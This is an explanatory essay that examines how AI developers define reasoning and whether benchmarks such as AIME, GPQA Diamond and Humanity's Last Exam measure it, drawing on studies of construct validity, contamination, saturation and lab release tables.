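# How AI labs define reasoning and whether benchmarks measure it

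## Reasoning models, benchmarks and validity

Reasoning models are language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) trained to write at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now make their own. The companies justify the name by citing scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Whether these scores show that a model reasons depends on the definition of reasoning, and the companies and their critics define it differently.

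Solving a famous problem has not settled whether AI models reason. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, used a 2021 insult for language models ironically in his title, but many readers missed the irony and scolded him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but doubted that current AI could have managed it without months of guidance from a gifted mathematician.

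Much of the disagreement concerns what happens inside the models. In interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts the results but rejects that explanation. He hypothesizes that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also grants that the models have become more accurate, but she worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, which makes it hard to trust on questions where nobody can check the answer.

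Some practitioners have lost patience with this debate. *The rise of reasoning machines*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, dismisses it as not worth repeating and defines reasoning as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. Current models easily meet that broad definition, but the critics have a narrower one in mind.

### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting it to assign more probability to the token that actually comes next.

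This objective favours plausible text, which can be wrong. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, point out that good textbooks print mistaken solutions to explain the mistake. A model that continues such a passage with the wrong solution has met its objective. At this stage, they argue, a valid conclusion is a by-product of producing likely wording. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with successful responses, and Chan et al. accept that correctness can fairly be measured from that point on.

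A model's chain of thought is the text it produces between the question and the final answer. Zhou (2025), a Google DeepMind researcher, illustrates this in the lecture *LLM Reasoning* with the task of joining the last letters of "artificial intelligence". A model can reply "le" at once, or it can first write that "artificial" ends in "l" and "intelligence" in "e", and then put the two together. In 2022 researchers found that they could get the longer kind of reply by showing a model worked examples, or just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Answers to simple logic and mathematics problems improved when they did this.

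Reasoning models write such chains without being prompted to, largely because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, writing out steps before each answer. An automatic checker compares each final answer with a key or, for a programming problem, runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. Zhou considers a reliable checker more important than the choice of learning algorithm, but notes that many tasks have no automatic checker.

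TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) explains that the model typically earns its reward for a correct final answer, whether or not the steps written before it are logically coherent. Better steps may well lead to more correct answers, so training can improve them indirectly, but the reward does not require better steps.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians distinguish three kinds of inference, which *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes as different ways of combining facts with a rule.

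- Deduction goes from a fact and a rule to a new fact: this animal is a robin, all robins are birds, so this animal is a bird.
- Induction goes from facts to a rule: every robin anyone has examined was a bird, so all robins are birds.
- Abduction goes from a rule and an observation back to a fact that would explain the observation: all robins are birds, this animal is a bird, so perhaps it is a robin.

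Of these, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. The bird in the last example could be a sparrow. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) gives the standard criterion that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. It also notes that mathematical proofs are entirely deductive and that mathematical reasoning in general is mostly deductive. A high score in mathematics is therefore mainly evidence about deduction, rather than about the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to work back from symptoms to a disease.

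### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and distinguishes the task and the metric from the phenomenon they are together meant to represent. One example it gives is GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

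The resulting score, final-answer accuracy, is the share of questions on which the last answer matches the key. Exact matching takes little effort and leaves no room for a marker's opinion, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review used it at least in part. However, it ignores the working. In one of Zhou's examples, about a woman who sells her spare eggs at $2 each, a model correctly sets up 2 × (16 − 4 − 3) but evaluates it as 26 instead of 18, and scores zero, the same as for a wrong guess. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025), a paper from a team at Apple, objects to tests of this kind because they don't show the reasoning traces and often suffer from contamination.

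Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because public questions spread across the web and developers train on web data. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which a whole field works to raise one score and keeps the techniques that suit that test. The effect is much like having seen the questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends private test sets for this reason. Private sets protect better against leaked questions than against this gradual selection of techniques.

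A benchmark can also stop being informative through saturation, when top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They treated a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05, and dropped four benchmarks for this reason.

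### Kinds of validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The property is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures it. Reasoning, unlike height, can't be measured directly, so the claim that a benchmark measures it needs an argument, which can draw on several kinds of evidence.

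Face validity, the weakest kind, means that a test looks like it measures the right thing. A competition geometry problem, for example, looks like a test of reasoning. Appearances can mislead, as Desai and colleagues found with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question is not answerable. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks.

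A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. A reasoning test made up only of proofs would miss induction and abduction. Much smaller gaps can also matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

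Convergent validity is agreement among tests of the same construct. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses these three tests as its example, and requires both convergence and discriminating power before anyone treats the scores as an estimate of a general capability.

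That second requirement is discriminant validity, meaning that scores on a test should agree less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which reasoning scores correlate with working memory but not at all with social intelligence. Desai and colleagues asked only for a weaker correlation between constructs than within them. They did not find this for reasoning and knowledge, since rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another.

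They then checked the result question by question. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two ability scores per model should predict its right and wrong answers better than one score does. Adding the second score improved predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By this measure, reasoning tests differ from one another at least as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

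A single general factor, with stronger models doing better at nearly everything, could produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not establish that the reasoning tests are really knowledge tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove this factor. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared construct did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two reasoning tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice.

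Criterion validity is a test's agreement with an outside measure that people already trust. For a reasoning test, that measure might be the marks expert mathematicians give to the same models' full written proofs. Such a measure is hard to find. Desai and colleagues note that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated. A new test can therefore usually be compared only with other unvalidated tests.

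Only 53% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity. Of the reviewed papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. In *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) argue that reasoning has to be defined first, because without a definition nobody can check whether a reasoning test is valid.

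### Five solvers with the same answer

Consider the question "What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5?" The answer is 1. Since 7 leaves remainder 2, 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 2^100. 2^100 is the product of 25 factors of 2^4, or 16, each of which leaves remainder 1, so the product does too. Suppose five solvers all answer 1.

- One has met the question before and recalls the answer.
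- One has noticed that questions like this, with a big round exponent, usually have the answer 1, and uses that as a shortcut.
- One writes out the valid steps above.
- One writes invalid steps: 7 leaves remainder 2, 100 is even, and 2 raised to any even power leaves remainder 1. The last claim is false, since 2^2 leaves 4.
- One gives the answer with no visible steps, and might be doing any of these things or something else entirely.

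All five get full marks for final-answer accuracy, and a checker in reinforcement learning would reward them equally. Changing the exponent can distinguish some of them. For 7^50, the correct remainder is 4, but the shortcut and the invalid steps both still give 1.

Four definitions of reasoning are in use, and how many of the five reasoned depends on which one is applied. Burnell and colleagues treat reasoning as an ability to reach valid conclusions, and judge it by what a system accomplishes, regardless of mechanism. Zhou defines reasoning in a language model as the intermediate steps, or tokens, it generates between input and output. Lawrence and Maasch reserve the word for a process that applies rules exactly to beliefs and evidence, so under their definition a right answer alone never proves that reasoning took place. The fourth definition is success on unfamiliar problems. It draws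 on François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

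## Which tests the labs report as evidence of reasoning

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, often with a short label for each test, such as "coding" or "academic reasoning". The tests and labels show what the company offers as evidence that the model reasons.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the 2025 announcements of 139 models from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 benchmarks. They left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, because they wanted to know how developers advertise their models.

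The developers had few tests in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% were reported for only one model. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most common, the mathematics competition HMMT 2025, appeared in 16.0%.

To rank the benchmarks, Baack and colleagues combined the number of developers using each one with the number of releases, so that a company with dozens of releases could not push its favourites to the top. These six tests ranked high and bear most directly on reasoning:

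- AIME (2025 edition first, 2024 edition fifth) is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond (second) has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology.
- LiveCodeBench (third) has programming problems. Its authors add new ones over time, so that testers can choose problems newer than the model.
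- MMLU-Pro (fourth) is a harder version of MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It adds six wrong options to each question and includes more college-level problems.
- MMMU (sixth) has college-level questions that combine text with images.
- Humanity's Last Exam (ninth) has questions at the edge of academic knowledge, each with one definite answer.

Developers' preferences also differed by group. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for models with downloadable weights and fourteenth for closed models.

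By the audit's classification, ten of the top fifteen benchmarks test mathematics at least in part, three test coding, and the other two test factual recall and instruction following. The count of ten is slightly high because it includes GPQA Diamond, which has no mathematics section.

### Why mathematics, science and coding dominate

Answers in mathematics and coding are easy to mark because a program can check them. Science questions are just as easy to mark if they are multiple-choice or ask for a number. An essay on the causes of a war needs a human or another AI model to mark it, and two markers may disagree. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching, while only 17.1% used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings, even as one metric among several.

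Mathematicians and programmers also hold regular competitions, which supply new questions with agreed answers. Baack and colleagues observe that this has largely standardised evaluation in the two fields. Olympiads do the same for some of the sciences. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on hard problems, on the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry and on problems from the programming site Codeforces. In physics and chemistry it used only the theory papers, although human contestants also do laboratory work.

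A new contest does not stay difficult for AI models for long. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025 without tools, in OpenAI's own tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 95%, or 100% with code execution. Both results came out before the end of 2025.

Automatic checks also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice in the subjects that are easiest to test. Their progress in those subjects may be real. But mathematics is prominent in release tables because developers can check the answers, so its prominence doesn't show what they think reasoning is.

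In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) sorted 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into seven types. After 2023, the three companies adopted many more tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning about images. They adopted no new tests of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension, although researchers had published several. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses such as coding may partly explain the choice.

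### What subjects the tests cover

Four of the six tests cover more than one subject. Baack and colleagues give these shares of questions:

| Benchmark | Subjects |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, other 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% |
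| MMMU | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social science 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mathematics and physics 11% each; chemistry and law 9% each; engineering 8%; business, economics, health and psychology 7% each; biology 6%; philosophy 4%; computer science and history 3% each; other 8% |

They argue that these tests, along with the original MMLU, are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but concentrate on science, technology and mathematics. This criticism best fits GPQA Diamond, which is entirely natural science, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is about four-fifths technical. It fits MMLU-Pro less well, because about half of its questions are technical and it has as many questions on law as on chemistry.

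GPQA Diamond is the narrowest of these tests and one of the most widely reported as evidence of reasoning. Nine out of ten of its questions are about chemistry or physics.

### Definitions by implication

Baack and colleagues also read the papers that introduced these four tests and MMLU. All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference, so readers have to infer it from how the papers use the words.

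Two of the papers appear to treat reasoning as whatever a model still needs once it has the relevant knowledge. MMLU-Pro examines the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and reports that it often had trouble with logical reasoning even when it recalled the right information. MMMU similarly describes a reasoning error as one in which the model understands the text and image and recalls the relevant facts, but still draws the wrong inference. For example, a model that knows the gas laws but concludes that heating a sealed container lowers its pressure would be making a reasoning error. If it reached that conclusion because it didn't know the gas laws, it would be making a knowledge error.

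This is a sensible way to sort mistakes, but both kinds lose one mark in the benchmark score, and a correct answer gets the same credit whether it was recalled or reasoned out. When a test requires background knowledge but is not meant to measure it, Bean and colleagues recommend first testing that knowledge separately and then adjusting the scores.

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam instead aim for questions that nobody can answer by simply looking them up. GPQA calls its questions "Google-proof" because it was built for research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise an AI whose answers they can't easily check. That research needs questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, even with the internet. Humanity's Last Exam asked for "non-searchable" questions so that models could not rely on memory or simple retrieval.

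A question can be hard to look up without requiring any inference. The name of a village schoolmaster in 1840 might survive in a single parish register. Almost nobody could find it, but anyone who had read the register could answer at once. Conversely, thousands of web pages give Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, yet a student who has never seen the proof needs ingenuity to come up with it. Baack and colleagues make the general point that requiring questions to be "non-searchable" conflates scarce information with a difficult task.

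The requirement also depends on who is searching. GPQA's standard is a non-expert using easily found internet sources. A language model has trained on far more specialist text than such a person could read, so it may simply recall an answer that the person could not find.

Searching seems to help even on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to resist it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives scores for five models with and without web search and the ability to run code. With these tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44.4% to 51.4%, Gemini 3 Pro from 37.5% to 45.8%, GPT-5.2 from 34.5% to 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 40.0% to 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33.2% to 49.0%. Some of the gain may have come from running code rather than searching.

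Some of the papers also treat reasoning as a matter of degree. Humanity's Last Exam aims to test "deep" reasoning, and MMLU-Pro calls mathematics and physics "reasoning-focused" but history and law "knowledge-heavy". Baack and colleagues object that the papers tie deeper reasoning to specialist expertise without examining the assumption. A puzzle about which of five neighbours owns the fish is a counterexample, since it can take a long chain of deductions and no expertise. Law also requires reasoning, for example when a judge applies an old precedent to new facts.

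### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Final-answer accuracy means little if the answer key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues report that the review found peer-reviewed research directly conflicting with the answers to 29% of these questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The test's design may have contributed, because its questions have answers that nobody can look up and few reviewers can check.

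Conflicting evidence does not prove that an answer key is wrong, and the review did not cover mathematics, the largest subject in the test. Chemistry, biology and medicine together make up 18% of the questions. If the same rate applied to all of them, about 5% of the whole exam would be in dispute. That would make a lead of two or three points doubtful, but it could not explain the largest gaps, such as the 17 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra in the score table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

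Developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam after FutureHouse published its review, and more than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 audit came after that date. By August 2026, however, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported scores on a version called HLE-Verified.

### How often benchmark papers define what they measure

Loose definitions are common well beyond these five papers. For the review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts then assessed those that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 18.5% targeted reasoning, compared with 8.1% that targeted alignment.

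The review found that 78.2% of the 445 benchmarks defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure. Since 47.8% of those definitions were contested, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The review does not give a separate figure for reasoning benchmarks.

These percentages are approximate because the experts did not always agree. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

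The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses tests that companies publish on their own, which are becoming more important. In the 2025 audit, Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the highlighted benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. In 36 cases, a developer had evaluated its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created.

Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't agree on a definition, authors should at least say what doesn't count as reasoning, such as repeating a memorised answer. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of the better cases. Its creators say that it uses basic arithmetic to probe "informal reasoning", and that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they ask for more care when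 people treat a score on mathematics problems as a score for logical reasoning.

### What the labs now call reasoning

Developers often disagree about what a given test measures, and some change their minds between releases. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements citing it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all labelled it "reasoning" in some announcements, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence of agent abilities. xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba's labels included "text".

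Some of this variety is reasonable. A hard programming problem requires both reasoning and knowledge of a programming language, so either label could be right. "Text" and "cost-efficient intelligence" are harder to defend as descriptions of what the test measures.

The labels still differed in 2026. The table below compares the February model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's September announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and the product page for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. ARC-AGI, in the last row, is a family of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper.

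| Test | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic reasoning | Academic | Multidisciplinary reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific knowledge | Academic | Not listed |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract reasoning puzzles | Abstract reasoning | Not listed |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, calls HLE-Diamond, a variant of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of "reasoning and knowledge" in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The label for GPQA Diamond is the most surprising. Google DeepMind now files the test under knowledge, although its questions were written so that people could not answer them by looking things up.

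In these tables, the labs label only a few tests "reasoning". Humanity's Last Exam is the only one of the 14 benchmarks on Anthropic's page with that label. OpenAI uses it for one of its nine groups of tests, which contains only the three versions of ARC-AGI. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a more recent model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind sorts the benchmarks into eight categories, none of them called reasoning.

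Some of the most popular tests of 2025 have also disappeared from Google DeepMind's tables. AIME was already missing in February. The August table for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, omits AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Besides HLE-Verified, that table applies the word "reasoning" to a test of bioinformatics research, in its description, and to a test on reading charts, in its name.

### The shift to agent tasks

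Agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, now make up much of what the labs report. Baack and colleagues already saw this change during 2025. As the year went on, announcements included more tests of agents and fewer tests of mathematics, coding, and reasoning and knowledge. All 12 of the benchmarks they classed as strategic planning were new that year.

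By late 2026, the labs reported mostly on agent tasks and professional work. The main headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* are about professional documents, computer use, code and cybersecurity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI highlighted results on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work, and on scientific, coding and legal tasks. Most of the tests on Anthropic's page are similar, with categories such as "agentic coding", "business workflows" and "computer use".

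Saturation is one likely reason labs report some tests less often. OpenAI lists GPQA Diamond scores for six models from three companies, and they all fall between 92.6% and 96.0%, which leaves little difference to advertise. Deveci and Ataman found that on 27 of 52 benchmarks, a model from at least one of the three companies they studied had passed 80%, and that companies tended to report a test less often, or drop it, once their models did well on it. Customers' priorities are another likely reason, since a business choosing a model probably cares more about finished work than about contest mathematics.

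Agent tasks make it harder to tell how much of a score is due to reasoning. To find and repair a fault in a large program, a model has to draw inferences, but it also has to use its tools correctly, keep track of files and follow instructions, and improvement in any of these could raise its score. Bean and colleagues use "agentic capabilities" as an example of an ability made up of several others, and recommend measuring each part separately. Long tasks do have an advantage over multiple-choice exams, because a model is unlikely to guess its way through dozens of steps that depend on one another.

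The newer tests have the same problems with labels and comparisons as the older ones. OpenAI labels Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, "academic", while Anthropic labels it "agentic scientific research" and Google DeepMind labels it "science and math". The companies also sometimes report different scores for the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% on version 0.1 of the test in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables, but 43.3% on the same version in Google DeepMind's.

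## Reasoning as an ability judged by results

The labs' release tables do not define reasoning, but in Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. Reasoning is one of the framework's ten faculties, or abilities. For each faculty, they ask what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Under this framework, a model that reliably reaches the right conclusions can reason, regardless of how it works internally.

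They refer to *Vision*, a 1982 book by the neuroscientist David Marr, for the distinction between what a system does and how it does it. For example, an abacus and a pocket calculator work in completely different ways, but anyone can check the sums to see whether each of them adds. Defining reasoning by results is also practical, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so nobody outside the company could apply a definition that depended on the mechanism.

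### What the framework counts as reasoning

The framework's appendix divides reasoning into deduction, induction, abduction, analogical reasoning and mathematical reasoning. Analogical reasoning uses similarities between two situations to infer unknown properties of one of them. Mathematical reasoning here means calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra.

"Valid" in the definition must have a looser meaning than in logic, since only deduction guarantees its conclusion. For example, a doctor can reason well from the symptoms and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

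The appendix also says that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. This fits poorly with the decision to ignore how a system works, because pattern matching is a way of getting an answer. Testers who look only at results can't tell pattern matching from reasoning when it gives right answers, so they can apply the exclusion only indirectly, by choosing problems on which pattern matching gives wrong answers.

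Burnell and colleagues treat problem solving as a separate faculty that combines reasoning with several others. To solve a problem, a system has to understand it, retrieve relevant knowledge, break it into sub-goals, plan a sequence of actions and carry out the plan.

Their example of an existing benchmark for problem solving is Humanity's Last Exam. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled the same exam "academic reasoning". Under the company's own framework, the exam tests more than reasoning, so a model could fail a question because it lacked a fact or planned badly.

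Many other popular tests probably belong in the same category. The framework lists mathematical problem solving, which seems to cover AIME. It also lists algorithmic problem solving, which it calls a key part of writing code, so LiveCodeBench seems to belong there too. Another ability on the list is "fluid reasoning", the ability to find patterns and apply them to novel problems, which is close to what the ARC-AGI puzzles require.

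It is less clear which existing tests would measure reasoning itself. Burnell and colleagues say that useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but they do not list reasoning. The hackathon they launched when they announced the framework, to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps, also left out reasoning. It covered learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition.

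### The three-stage protocol

In the first stage of Burnell and colleagues' proposed protocol, testers give a system a broad set of tasks. Each task should target a particular ability, so that a failure points to a specific weakness. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people, and their formats should vary because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores.

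In the second stage, testers give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. Tools are a difficult case because a system that looks up a historical event online is not showing what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

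In the third stage, testers draw up a cognitive profile, which shows what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 30% at social cognition. A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would do at least as well as half the sample on each one. The profile should also show how uncertain each estimate is, since tasks can be poorly written or fail to isolate a faculty, and a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

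The paper gives three hypothetical profiles but none of a real model. It describes how results could show that a system reasons, but does not yet supply those results.

### Reasoning in *A Definition of AGI*

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real models. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they measure it by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The ten abilities they test come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score.

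One of the ten is "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve novel problems that learned habits alone can't solve. It has five parts:

| Part | Weight | Test and pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2% | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2% |
| Induction | 4% | Raven's matrices, scored against people | 2% |
| Theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) | 2% | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2% |
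| Planning | 1% | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench BlocksWorld | 1% |
| Adaptation | 1% | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0% |

In a Raven's matrix, the test taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and fills in the missing shape. In the card-sorting test, they infer the sorting rule from feedback and must notice when it changes without warning. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 7% out of a possible 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero on all five parts.

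GPT-4 could have scored zero and still answered some questions correctly. For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues used two private sets of matrices, presented both as images and in words. Each format is worth up to 2%. A model gets nothing for scoring below the human median, 1% for reaching it, and the full 2% for reaching the 90th percentile. About half of all people would also score zero for induction under this rule, though nobody would conclude that they can't reason.

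Some of the scoring depends on judgement. A model that passes LogiQA earns the deduction points if it also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. The pass marks for theory of mind and planning are only minimum requirements, so a grader has to decide whether the model has done enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may disagree and that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the choices about adapting and weighting the tests were specific to AI and need to be disclosed, although the underlying theory of human abilities was not devised to judge AI.

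Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind both judge reasoning by results, but they also differ on which abilities it includes. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning and theory of mind, which Burnell and colleagues put under executive functions and social cognition. They leave out arithmetic and algebra, which they put under a separate mathematical ability on which GPT-5 scored the full 10%. Only deduction and induction appear under reasoning in both schemes.

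### The argument from parity

If a candidate solves enough unfamiliar problems on a logic test, an employer concludes that they can reason, without inspecting their brain. The argument from parity is that the same evidence should be enough for a machine, unless there is a relevant difference between the person and the machine. Anyone who accepts a model's answers but denies that it reasons then has to say what that difference is.

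Judging reasoning by its results is a much older idea than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "think" and replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game that people could carry out without agreeing on a definition. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Turing did not treat success in the game as logically sufficient for thought.

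Models may reach their answers by different methods than people do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to conclude from this that models lack an ability. They imagine a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition, but not the one people use. In their view, this model can add because its method works generally, whereas a model that had only memorised a large set of sums could not.

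The argument from parity can support the claim that a model is able to reason, but good results alone can't support Bubeck's claim that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. (Bubeck also appeals to the models' usefulness, which is a separate argument.) *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of taking human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms. Good results are even further from establishing Cappelen and Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", discussed in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires.

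### Tests designed for people

A more serious difference is that people have small working memories and limited time to practise. These limits help make human tests informative. Someone who solves an unfamiliar matrix puzzle has probably worked it out, because few people have seen enough of these puzzles to recognise the answer. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that language models can draw on far more practice material and old tests than a person could memorise, and calls intelligence tests wholly inappropriate for machines.

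In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make this objection more generally. They argue that test designers choose and calibrate the questions on a human test for a particular population, so a score may not mean the same thing outside it. They compare this to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

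They say that comparing two populations requires measurement invariance. This means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait should have the same probability of each score. In a simple version, the score X on a question is

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the level of the trait, λ is how strongly the question depends on it, α is a baseline and ε is random noise. Suppose that people have to reason to answer a question but models can recall the answer. Then λ is large for people and close to zero for models, and equal scores would not indicate equal reasoning.

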